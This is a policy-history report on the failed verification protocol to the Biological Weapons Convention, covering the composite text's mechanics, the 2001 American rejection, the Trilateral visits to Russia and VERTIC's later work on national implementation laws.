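# VERTIC on the failed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and on compliance since

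## The treaty, the draft protocol and VERTIC

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, and in May 2025 Kiribati became its 189th member. The treaty has no inspectors and no agreed system of verification. Verification means gathering and weighing information under common rules to judge whether a state complies with its duties, though states disagree about how much certainty the term implies. From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a legally binding addition, the protocol, that would have created a verification system, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation that studies treaty verification, followed those talks closely. It has since worked on national laws, on investigations and, more recently, on monitoring again.

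### A ban that depends on purpose

BWC members may not develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless both the kind and the amount are justified by disease prevention, protection or other peaceful uses. They also may not hold weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war. A treaty overview by NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that the ban extends to transfers and that states with existing stocks had nine months to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use.

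The treaty bans germs according to their purpose and contains no list of forbidden ones. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, but not to prepare an attack. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. It has kept the ban up to date as biology advances, but it also means that finding the bacteria does not by itself prove a violation. Equipment poses the same problem, since a fermenter can grow microbes for a vaccine or for a weapon. This overlap, known as dual use, is much of the reason compliance is hard to check.

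The states that drafted the treaty knew that compliance would be hard to verify. In 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley told the disarmament conference in Geneva that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological warfare. He argued that the agents looked the same as those needed for medicine, and that a building the size of a large garage could secretly produce a militarily significant quantity. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023), a briefing by the head of the treaty's small support unit, quotes that speech and a document from the first review conference in 1980. The document recorded the understanding that the treaty would rest on national means of verification, with each state policing its own territory. Britain's 1969 draft had gone further than the final treaty in some respects, notably on investigating alleged use, and some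 important states stayed outside the treaty at first because they thought its provisions inadequate.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council. In 1986 members also agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, which nobody checks on site.

### From expert study to composite text

Iraq's biological weapons programme drew international attention during the 1991 Gulf War and led the BWC's members to reconsider the treaty's lack of verification. That September they set up a panel of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only. The Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth chaired it.

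The panel identified 21 measures. Some worked at a distance, such as satellite surveillance and the reading of scientific publications. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments. The experts assessed, among other things, how well each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and how much it would put commercial secrets at risk. According to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), no single measure could determine whether a state was breaking the treaty. Some combinations did better, and declarations were the measure the panel's rapporteurs most often wanted to combine with others. But combining measures left some weaknesses in place and made a few worse. The panel concluded that some measures would strengthen the treaty and could raise confidence "to varying degrees",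 but it did not conclude that inspectors could reliably catch a violator.

A special conference in 1994 considered the report and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all BWC members, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. Its mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and the peaceful scientific cooperation promised in the treaty. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) describe the result as a package in which verification was one part, although people have called it a "verification protocol" ever since. Two of the three took part in the negotiations as diplomats. They recall that by the end most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of enhancing confidence in compliance.

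The group began work in 1995 and moved in 1997 to a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked every disputed phrase. By spring 2001 about 1,100 pairs of brackets remained. On 30 March Tóth, who chaired this group too, issued his own compromise, the 210-page composite text. Rissanen (2001) reported from Geneva in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that Tóth told delegates he meant it to make "all delegations unhappy".

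### How the composite text would have worked

The draft aimed mainly to give states more information about, and access to, sites that a government could use for weapons work, on the theory, as NTI puts it, that transparency makes cheating harder. The details below come mostly from two close readings of the draft: Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, written for the Arms Control Association in Washington, and Pearson, Dando and Sims's *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001), a University of Bradford study. The Bradford study supports the protocol and finds almost every compromise reasonable, so its article-by-article account is more useful than its verdicts.

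A new Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, would have run the system. Its Technical Secretariat would have collected declarations and sent out teams. A conference of all member states would have met once a year to set policy and respond to violations. An Executive Council of 51 elected states would have made most of the contested decisions. Its seats would have been divided by region: 12 for the Western group, 11 for Africa, nine for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven each for Eastern Europe and for East Asia and the Pacific, and five for West and South Asia.

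**Declarations.** Within 180 days of joining, each state would have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and its entry into the BWC, and its defensive work over the previous ten years. After that it would have reported every year by 30 April. The yearly list covered:

- biodefence programmes, meaning research to protect a state's own troops and population;
- laboratories with the highest level of biological containment;
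- laboratories at the next level down, if they exceeded 100 square metres and had made vaccines, done certain other production or genetically modified a listed agent;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size;
- specified work with listed agents and toxins;
- plants that produced vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest-control agents under specified conditions.

Rissanen explains that the draft protocol would have required a state to declare every biodefence site that did certain kinds of work, such as research on virulence, and had at least 15 person-years of effort or more than 15 staff. A state with fewer than ten such sites could instead have declared the largest ones, up to 80% of the total effort. A state that met neither test would still have had to declare sites with more than two staff. Some delegations feared that this would treat large and small programmes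 unequally.

A state that was six months late with its yearly declaration would have lost access to other states' declarations. After a longer delay, it could have lost its council seat or its vote.

The organisation could have made at most 120 visits a year, with between half and three-quarters going to declared sites chosen at random. A state's chance of selection would have risen with the number of sites it declared. Each state with declared sites would have received at least two random visits in five years but no more than seven in any one year, and no single site would have received more than three in five years. Certain plants that make other microbial products for public sale, such as antibiotics, would have been exempt until the protocol's first review conference.

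Under the draft protocol, the host would have had 14 days' notice of a random visit by at most four people. The host would have decided how much the team saw, and only the host would have operated the cameras. If it refused access to a room, the team could not have mentioned the refusal in its report, a restriction that frustrated several delegations. A second kind of visit, at a state's own invitation, would have offered technical advice or help with declarations.

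The draft protocol had a separate clarification procedure for doubts about a declaration. The questioned state would have had 30 days to reply in writing, and meetings would have followed if the reply did not settle the matter. The director-general could then have suggested that the state offer a visit. If the state made no offer within 21 days, the council could have imposed a visit with seven days' notice, deciding by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The host would have had the same protections as in a random visit. If the doubt concerned a site that a state had failed to declare, that state could have chosen a looser consultation process instead.

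Under the draft protocol, any member could have requested an investigation if it suspected a breach of the BWC itself. A field investigation would have covered an area of suspected weapons use or an unusual outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would have covered a particular site. The request had to contain evidence, and press reports alone did not qualify. The director-general would have checked the request and passed it to the council, whose voting rule depended on the accusation. Delegates called a rule "red light" if the investigation went ahead unless the council stopped it, and "green light" if the council had to approve it first.

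| Request | Council's rule | If all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Field: alleged use on the requesting state's territory | Red light, three-quarters to stop | 39 votes to stop |
| Field: alleged use on another state's territory | Red light, simple majority to stop | 26 votes to stop |
| Field: outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Red light, two-thirds to stop | 34 votes to stop |
| Field: outbreak on another state's territory | Green light, simple majority to approve | 26 votes to start |
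| Facility | Green light, simple majority to approve | 26 votes to start |

Pearson and colleagues regard the council's power to send investigators in all five cases as the system's essential last resort. But an investigation would have been easiest to launch when a state reported an attack on itself, and harder when a state suspected secret production in another state's laboratory. Many Western delegations had wanted red-light voting for facility investigations too.

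The draft would also have required members to pass laws applying the BWC's bans to people on their territory and to their citizens abroad, and to report yearly totals for exports of certain dual-use equipment. Inspectors would not have enforced these duties. The protocol needed 65 ratifications, including a minimum number from each region, to take effect.

### A vaccine plant under the composite text

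Suppose a state's only relevant site is a plant that makes enough anthrax vaccine for cattle to require declaration. The state declares the plant by 30 April. Because it is the state's only declared site, it will receive two or three random visits in any five years. For each visit, four people arrive after two weeks' notice and compare the site with the declaration as far as the host allows. They may stay up to two days longer if the state wants technical help.

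Another member then reads the declaration, notices that the fermenters seem far too big for the vaccine output and asks for an explanation. If the host uses all the time available and offers nothing, the written reply takes 30 days, the wait for an invitation takes another 21 and the notice for an imposed visit takes seven. That adds up to 58 days before anyone enters, not counting the meetings or the council's debate. The imposed visit also needs up to 34 votes.

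Now the same member accuses the plant of growing anthrax for weapons. It should consult the host first where possible, but it need not go through the clarification procedure. The investigation goes ahead if 26 members of a full council vote for it. The host must be told at least 12 hours before the team lands and must open the plant within 108 hours (four and a half days) of that notice. Up to 25 investigators may then work for 84 hours, starting with the least intrusive methods. The host may shroud equipment, close off sensitive areas unrelated to the accusation and refuse all sampling. It has the final say on access, but it must make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to answer the concern in some other way. If the council finds a serious breach, it can refer the matter to the conference, which may suspend the state's rights. In urgent cases, the council can go directly to the United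 Nations.

A legitimate plant and one used for weapons would both have fermenters, anthrax cultures and trained staff. Investigators would have had to look for things that did not fit, such as output with no customer or gaps in the production records. The Netherlands and Canada had carried out a trial inspection of a large vaccine facility during the VEREX study, and Britain had tried one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries told the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts that the access given had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials provided evidence about this risk to industry, but because the plants were cooperative, they could not show whether a team would have spotted a concealed weapons programme.

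### VERTIC and its publications

The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) began as a charity in 1986. In June 1989 it launched the newsletter *Trust & Verify* because, according to VERTIC's *Thirty years of Trust & Verify* (2019), there was a need for a bulletin "dealing solely with verification". It also published a *Verification Yearbook*, with longer chapters on arms control, the environment and other fields. The mission statement in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002) commits it to promoting "effective and efficient verification" as a way of building confidence in international agreements. VERTIC therefore came to the protocol already in favour of treaty verification in general.

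The MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust paid for the 2002 Yearbook. Governments have paid for much of VERTIC's other work. In a 2025 history of VERTIC's work on the BWC, Larry MacFaul names Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States as funders, along with the European Union. VERTIC has therefore received money from governments that wanted the protocol as well as from the United States, which rejected it.

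MacFaul also notes that staff, outside experts and practitioners wrote VERTIC's articles on the negotiations, and the 2002 Yearbook carries a notice that the views in it are not necessarily VERTIC's. The Yearbook's co-editor, Trevor Findlay, accuses the United States in his introduction of having "sabotaged" the protocol talks. Jenni Rissanen, who had covered the talks for the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, wrote the chapter on the BWC, and the British weapons inspector David Kelly wrote one on lessons for biological inspections. In July 2025, the independent researcher Jean Pascal Zanders wrote in *Trust & Verify* that the treaty needs "a significant upgrade", though he denied that its gaps make it a weak instrument.

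A statement counts as VERTIC's position only if VERTIC issued it in its own name, as in a mission statement or an unsigned institutional brief. A signed article by a staff member is that person's argument, but also good evidence of thinking inside the organisation. An invited chapter represents only its author's views, even if VERTIC chose the subject and published the chapter.

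## The dispute over the protocol and its collapse

VERTIC urged the Ad Hoc Group to agree on a protocol as the foundation for a strong verification regime, in a statement to the group's last session, which opened on 23 July 2001. VERTIC issued that statement in its own name, but individuals signed its other main publications on the subject that year. Daniel Feakes, who later headed the treaty's support unit, wrote a briefing paper analysing the composite text. Henrietta Wilson wrote a research report on the protocol's politics, science and industry, and Marie Chevrier wrote a Yearbook chapter subtitled "the protocol that almost was".

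Six days after the United States rejected the draft, Oliver Meier, a VERTIC staff member, argued in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that a treaty without the Americans could make sense. He made the case again in *Financial Times Deutschland* a week later. Under the draft's rules, the protocol could have taken effect without American ratification. But the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the other states would first have had to find a way around that requirement.

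Trevor Findlay, VERTIC's executive director, defended imperfect verification in his introduction to VERTIC's 2002 Yearbook. He conceded that complete certainty is virtually never possible and that inspectors cannot prove that a state has hidden nothing, but they can do slow detective work and long-term monitoring. Findlay dismissed the argument that a weak system lulls governments into a false sense of security, because the United States, with its unrivalled intelligence, would keep looking for violators whatever the inspectors reported. That is a fair answer for the United States, but it is less reassuring for the many members that lack such intelligence and would have relied on the inspectors.

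### The American objections and the replies

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave the group his government's reasons on 25 July. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter states seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He added that redrafting would not help because the approach itself was flawed.

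The negotiators had taken much of that approach from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors. Mahley thought the comparison misleading. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Inspectors can visit each one regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, if not tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. States would therefore have declared a nearly arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to want biological weapons. Two weeks earlier Lacey (2001), a State Department official, had told Congress that the treaty was inherently difficult to verify.

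Some supporters of a protocol accepted much of this. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, recalls in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, but believed that more openness could deter violations. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), describe a "web of deterrence" in which a protocol would work alongside controls on dangerous germs, protective measures and the threat of sanctions or force. Together these would persuade a government that it would gain little from biological weapons and would probably be caught and punished.

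Mahley's arithmetic on random visits is hard to fault. With at most 120 visits a year worldwide, inspectors would have had almost no chance of coming across a secret weapons laboratory. But he said much less about investigations of suspected breaches, and he himself called the power to examine disease outbreaks important. Neither side had measured deterrence, and it is hard to see how they could have.

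Mahley described a dilemma over declaring biodefence work. If states had to declare only part of it, a violator could hide a weapons programme in exempt facilities. If they had to declare all of it, the risk to secret information would become "truly unbearable", above all for the United States, which had the largest biodefence programme. An article in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) answered that other states would generally find it reassuring to know the location and general nature of legitimate biodefence work, but that the same facts could do harm if they came out only through a leak.

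On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects: a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, a mock germ factory, and a plan to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain that could reportedly resist vaccines. The Defense Department called the work defensive and lawful. Some experts thought it broke the treaty, and Rissanen writes in the 2002 Yearbook that diplomats told her the United States had left it out of its yearly reports. The episode supports the *Bulletin*'s point about leaks, but it does not resolve Mahley's harder case, in which an enemy would learn from the details of defensive work what the defences cannot stop.

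Other complaints were more about rival delegations than the draft. Mahley objected to demands that states dissolve their joint export controls, and he warned that the text lacked provisions the United States needed for ratification. Yet he acknowledged that the text often reflected American views, and Ward writes that it mostly avoided the radical proposals on exports. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, thought the text was generous to the United States on every critical issue.

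Pearson and colleagues also doubted that the United States had pressed its objections as steadily as Mahley said. By their count, it had submitted about 16 of the group's 450 or so working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. In July 2000 it had joined the other G8 governments in promising to help conclude a "Verification Protocol" as early as possible in 2001. A count of papers doesn't capture what diplomats said in the negotiations, and Ward offers a better explanation. From 1995 to 2000, factions within the American government fought over how closely the protocol should follow the chemical treaty, and policy shifted slowly from a very modest protocol towards a broader one.

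Mahley was most specific about trade secrets. He argued that a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and that the layout of ordinary equipment can reveal how the plant runs so efficiently. A company would have to hide a great deal to protect its secrets, and doing so could prompt accusations from competitors or hostile governments. The trial inspections of the VEREX years had compromised no secrets, but the hosts had volunteered. British, American and Russian officials had visited one another's sites in much less friendly circumstances in the early 1990s.

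### What the visitors learned in the 1990s

David Kelly took part in all of those visits and described them in his chapter of VERTIC's 2002 Yearbook. They came about after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, defected to Britain in late 1989 with detailed knowledge of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that served as cover for weapons work. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited their experts to visit. In September 1992 the three governments formalised the arrangement in a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement.

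| Date | Visitors | Sites | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Aerosol test chambers, smallpox and plague research, implausible explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviets | Three American military sites and a vaccine contractor | Remains of the American weapons programme that ended in 1969 |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | Americans and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, again, Obolensk | At the first three, signs of weapons-related activity since 1975, including hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines |
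| February and March 1994 | Russians | Two Pfizer sites, an American animal-disease laboratory and Evans Medical in Liverpool | A derelict 1940s weapons plant at one Pfizer site; no prohibited activity at Evans |

Long negotiations over access gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories before the first visits, but the stories were unconvincing. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratory. In Leningrad, they said that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

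Kelly admits that the visits found no conclusive proof, but they confirmed what Pasechnik had reported about those sites and provided evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991. Kelly also credits the process with encouraging Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, to admit this in 1992. But the visits could not establish whether Russia had stopped. Russia never opened its military biological sites, and Kelly regarded Biopreparat as only the periphery of the programme. A legal definition of each "site" kept the visitors out of neighbouring buildings, and Russia's account of its past work fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The process ended in 1996, when the United States did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

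The Soviets saw derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and claimed that the Americans had a mothballed capability. Kelly considered this an obvious attempt to match the charges against Moscow. But a derelict weapons plant and a mothballed one can look much alike, and visitors need information from elsewhere to tell them apart. In the Soviet case, much of that information came from satellite images and two defectors, Pasechnik and Biopreparat's former deputy director.

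Most of Kelly's lessons follow from this. Inspectors need intelligence to plan a visit and test what their hosts tell them. They also need a full account of past weapons work, and the BWC's yearly reports cover too little to provide one. Notice is rarely as short as it seems, because government sites prepare in advance. An accused state will demand visits in return and so draw attention away from itself. Restrictions on access work only if the host cooperates closely, and a host that abuses them creates new suspicion. Kelly also warned that politics can influence technical judgement, as when Western assessments differed widely on whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

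The commercial visits went better than their reputation suggests. Evans Medical had government advisers on hand and handled the Russians' requests comfortably. Pfizer was so worried that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. But he concluded, citing Chevrier's chapter, that the hostile reaction of the company, and later of the American drug industry's trade association, contributed to the rejection of the protocol in 2001.

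Mahley had claimed that even the most intrusive inspections would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. The visits to Russia were incomplete, but they were useful because the visitors knew where to look and could question staff. A random visit under the draft protocol would have been a much weaker tool, because the team would have had no specific suspicion to pursue. An investigation would have come closer to Kelly's conditions, since it had to start from evidence. Kelly still doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish that Russia had given up biological weapons for good. But he also wrote that covert cheating was easy because the treaty had no verification procedures, and he wanted any future ones to take account of what had gone wrong in Russia.

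### Other states' demands

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had kept quiet. He blames the 1994 mandate, which gave every camp something to hold out for. Russia had insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria" and then proposed threshold quantities of germs and toxins. A facility holding less than the threshold would have counted as compliant whatever its purpose. This would have made the general purpose criterion ineffective, and Ward suspected that Russia wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme.

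The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had insisted that the mandate include scientific cooperation. Iran, India, Pakistan and China used that part of the mandate to attack export controls. Under their proposals, an exporting state would have had to license a sale if the recipient's government gave assurances of peaceful use. A panel of experts could have overruled a refusal, and a government defending its refusal would have had to reveal its intelligence. The same states wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments to coordinate controls on biological and chemical exports.

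States continued to make these demands after Tóth issued the composite text. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security, and Iran indicated that there would be no protocol without a settlement on exports. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran, but not Russia, called for a return to the bracketed rolling text. Ward's former job gave him reason to spread the blame, but he draws much of this account from the states' own working papers.

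Other accounts are less bleak than Ward's. He saw an approaching "train wreck" that spring, but Rissanen reported that the session closed with applause and some sense of accomplishment. When the talks resumed in July, according to Pearson and colleagues, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. Nine states had signed a paper in May demanding binding export guidelines, so at least some of those nine seem to have been willing to bargain from a text they disliked. Ward recalls that China and hard-line Non-Aligned states challenged the chairmen's texts for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, won concessions, and left most of those texts standing. He considered the discontent in 2001 far worse, but the United States rejected the protocol before anyone could test that judgement.

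In *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Tucker quotes Jez Littlewood, who wrote an insider's history of the talks, as finding that the protocol was not as close to completion as some later accounts claimed. Littlewood also judged it weaker than some of its supporters suggested and stronger than many of its critics suggested.

### From the rejection to a programme of meetings

Rumours about the American policy review had circulated for months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. But few states expected the United States to reject the negotiating format as well as the draft, as Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002). The regional groups blamed one another, and the session ended in the early hours of 18 August without agreement even on a report.

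That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. According to Rissanen's Yearbook chapter, some diplomats hoped the attacks would change American minds about the protocol, but on 1 November President George W. Bush proposed alternatives to it. These included national criminal laws, oversight of dangerous germs, expert teams for disease outbreaks, and responsible conduct by scientists. The CBW Conventions Bulletin's *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* described the American proposals as mostly old ideas for voluntary measures.

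The treaty's fifth review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. John Bolton, the American under secretary for arms control, accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya of running secret weapons programmes. He also accused Syria and Sudan, which were not full members of the treaty. The conference nevertheless moved towards a compromise on future meetings. The European Union wanted annual meetings and groups of experts, while the United States had proposed something more modest. Tóth, who was presiding, drafted a text close to the European Union's ideas.

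On 7 December, less than two hours before the scheduled close, the American delegation offered annual meetings on condition that the conference end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The proposal would have allowed expert groups but barred them from negotiating. Delegations from every region were dismayed. Meier wrote in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that most members, including many close American allies, thought it crucial to continue the protocol talks. The conference adjourned for eleven months to avoid a complete breakdown.

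By September 2002 the United States now opposed even the annual meetings and wanted a brief session that would only schedule the next review conference for 2006. In October South Africa suggested that members leave the protocol and the Ad Hoc Group unmentioned and agree on yearly meetings with expert support. When the conference resumed in November, members agreed to meet annually to discuss national laws, oversight of germs and toxins, responses to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks, the fight against infectious disease, and a code of conduct for scientists. The Ad Hoc Group still existed legally, as Ward notes, but by 2004 it had been inactive for three years.

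### The charge of sabotage

Two VERTIC writers accused the United States of sabotage. Meier made the accusation in the headline of a *Trust & Verify* article in early 2002, referring to the review conference. Findlay wrote in VERTIC's 2002 Yearbook that the United States had sabotaged the protocol negotiations "at the eleventh hour in late 2001". His date confuses two events, because the United States rejected the protocol in July and its last-minute move in December concerned the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

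The charge fits December better. Rissanen found that delegates generally felt the Americans had set out to derail the conference. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that disputes over non-compliance and technology transfers had already put the conference in trouble, and that some European and Non-Aligned governments used the American proposal as an excuse to shut it down and blame Washington. But Tóth said the final declaration was 95% ready, and Rissanen saw some room for agreement on non-compliance after the Americans softened their demands. The conference might have failed over those disputes anyway, but a demand made with under two hours left, which so many delegations were bound to reject, could hardly have saved it.

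"Sabotaged" is too strong a word for what the United States did in July. Mahley rejected the draft openly and gave reasons, many of which his delegation had raised before. The United States was entitled to refuse a treaty it did not want, but it also ruled out any amended version, which under the consensus rule ended the negotiation for everyone else too. Findlay attributed the refusal to fears for biodefence and commercial secrets, but Mahley had named both fears himself.

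Findlay also dismissed Bush's alternatives as window-dressing that had quietly disappeared. Many of them returned that November on the agenda for the annual meetings, though only as topics for discussion, not as obligations. He conceded that the United States was not the only sceptic of verification, naming ten other states, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, and wrote that many sceptics hid behind the American position. This puts him closer to Ward than his language suggests.

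Rissanen thought that Bolton's accusations had inadvertently strengthened the case for verification, because members had no agreed way to investigate them or to act together against a proven violator. The investigations that the United States proposed instead would have covered suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks but not facilities, so inspectors could not have used them to enter a laboratory like the one at Obolensk. The accused state would also have controlled the area under investigation.

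## What VERTIC worked on after 2001, and whether it can replace verification

### The yearly reports

The end of the protocol talks left BWC members with one regular source of information about each other's laboratories, the yearly confidence-building measures. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, explained the system to members in August 2025, and his briefing appears in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). A report covers the previous calendar year and falls due on 15 April. It has a cover sheet and six forms:

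- Form A, on research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes;
- Form B, on unusual outbreaks of disease;
- Form C, on scientific publications;
- Form E, on laws and regulations;
- Form F, on past offensive and defensive programmes;
- Form G, on plants that make vaccines.

Members deleted Form D in 2011 but have made no major change to the forms since 1991. On the cover sheet, a state can tick "nothing to declare" for any form.

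The declarations under the draft protocol would also have included much of this. But the protocol would have penalized late reports and sent inspectors to some of the sites. The present system does neither, and *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) points out that members still disagree about whether they are obliged to file at all.

Even so, participation has grown. Before 2021, no more than half of the members had filed in any one year. In 2024 a record 113 did. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that 108 of the 189 members had filed by 12 September 2025. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But only 63 members had filed in each of the previous six years, so about two-thirds have gaps in their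 recent filings.

As of August 2025, 65% of that year's filers had put their reports behind a password for other members only, so researchers and organisations such as VERTIC could read only about a third of them. Governments can read them all, but few seem to. At a workshop in late 2024, Feakes's unit polled about 60 national officials who deal with the reports. Of those who answered, 29% never looked at other states' reports, 30% hardly ever did and only 7% did so regularly. Feakes warned that the group was not strictly representative, though officials who travel to Geneva for such a workshop are probably more interested than most. Nobody is formally tasked with compiling or analysing the data, and the support unit has a staff of four.

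A government that has other information can still use a report by comparing the listed laboratories with satellite images or scientific papers and asking about anything that doesn't fit. But it can detect an omission only if it has another source. Other members learned of the three secret American biodefence projects from the *New York Times* in 2001, not from the yearly reports. A missing report also proves little, because a government may simply lack the means to prepare one. Nearly half of the officials in the poll said they needed guidance or significant help, and Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that the main obstacle was resources, not political will.

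Few people in Geneva claim more for the system than this. Feakes told members that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), one of a series of meeting reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, records general comments that states' reports can promote compliance but cannot be used to assess it. More detailed forms would help readers but might cause fewer states to file. In August 2026 members were still arguing about how to handle proposals to change the forms, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

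VERTIC has done little on the yearly reports itself. MacFaul's 2025 history of its BWC work covers nearly four decades of studies, tools and training without mentioning them. David Kelly complained in the 2002 Yearbook that the reports cover too little, but he was writing as an invited author. VERTIC's legal work may have helped indirectly. One of the obstacles Feakes listed is that many of the officials responsible have no legal power to demand information from other parts of their own government, and a national law can give them that power.

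### National laws

Article IV of the treaty requires each member to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. In 2003, when national legislation was on the agenda of the new annual meetings, VERTIC presented a study of how states were doing this. MacFaul calls it the first such study since the treaty took effect. It found significant gaps in states' laws, and many governments had a limited understanding of what the treaty required.

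MacFaul does not give the number of states or explain how VERTIC chose and assessed them, so his account is not enough to establish how widespread the gaps were. According to lecture notes from the University of Bradford, which draw on the study, legal measures necessarily differed between countries with different legal systems. In common-law countries, for instance, a treaty generally needs a domestic statute before the courts can apply it. Counting the states with a "BWC law" would therefore have been a poor way to measure the gaps.

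VERTIC then began to draft models for the missing laws. In 2005 and 2006 it produced a model law with the International Committee of the Red Cross, as well as a sample act. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists a VERTIC model law from March 2023 that also covers Security Council Resolution 1540. That 2004 resolution requires all states, including those outside the BWC, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

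In 2008 VERTIC received funding for a multi-year programme of legal help. Its *The National Implementation Measures (NIM) Programme* describes a team of lawyers, trained in both common and civil law, who work at a government's request. They first compare the country's existing laws with a survey template. According to VERTIC's *Legislative analysis tool*, the template also covers related duties under Resolution 1540 and several treaties. The lawyers can then hold workshops with ministries, comment on draft laws or help write them. A full set of laws would make work on biological weapons a crime, set safety and security rules for laboratories, control transfers of germs and equipment, and give officials enforcement powers.

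MacFaul writes that VERTIC has supported more than 150 states in this way and that laws have followed in states around the world, but does not say how many of those states passed one. VERTIC was also not the only influence. In *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, De Vries (2023) finds a clear rise in criminal laws on biological weapons over the previous 18 years and notes that it coincided with Resolution 1540. Some governments would probably have legislated without VERTIC's help, though perhaps later or less well.

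Outsiders can at least check the text of the laws. VERTIC and UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, built a public database of national laws implementing the BWC, which had 103 country profiles when Walsh and Drobysz (2024) described it. The database provides direct evidence of whether states have met their duty to legislate. A reader can see whether a state has banned the transfer of dangerous germs, but not whether customs officers enforce the ban.

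Laws work best against people the government wants to stop. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *National enforcement of proliferation and disarmament law* gives examples of cases for national investigators, including a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon and a company that breaks the rules on transfers. VERTIC (2012) told BWC members that it had used a recent study of how the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread to show the practical benefits of legislation. Scientists who do such studies work openly, and a regulator can inspect their laboratory or withdraw their licence.

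A government's own weapons programme is different, because the government also employs the police and prosecutors who would have to act against it. President Yeltsin issued a decree in 1992 prohibiting breaches of the treaty, but American and British visitors could not establish afterwards that the work had stopped. The decree was a welcome admission that there was work to prohibit, but it did not show that anyone had complied.

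In 2011 VERTIC's lawyers also recommended that the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court explicitly ban the use of chemical and biological weapons. The court's members adopted an amendment on biological weapons in 2017, and 24 states had accepted it by 2025. The amendment could expose an official to prosecution abroad, but a prosecutor would still need a source of evidence.

### Strengthening the treaty in parts

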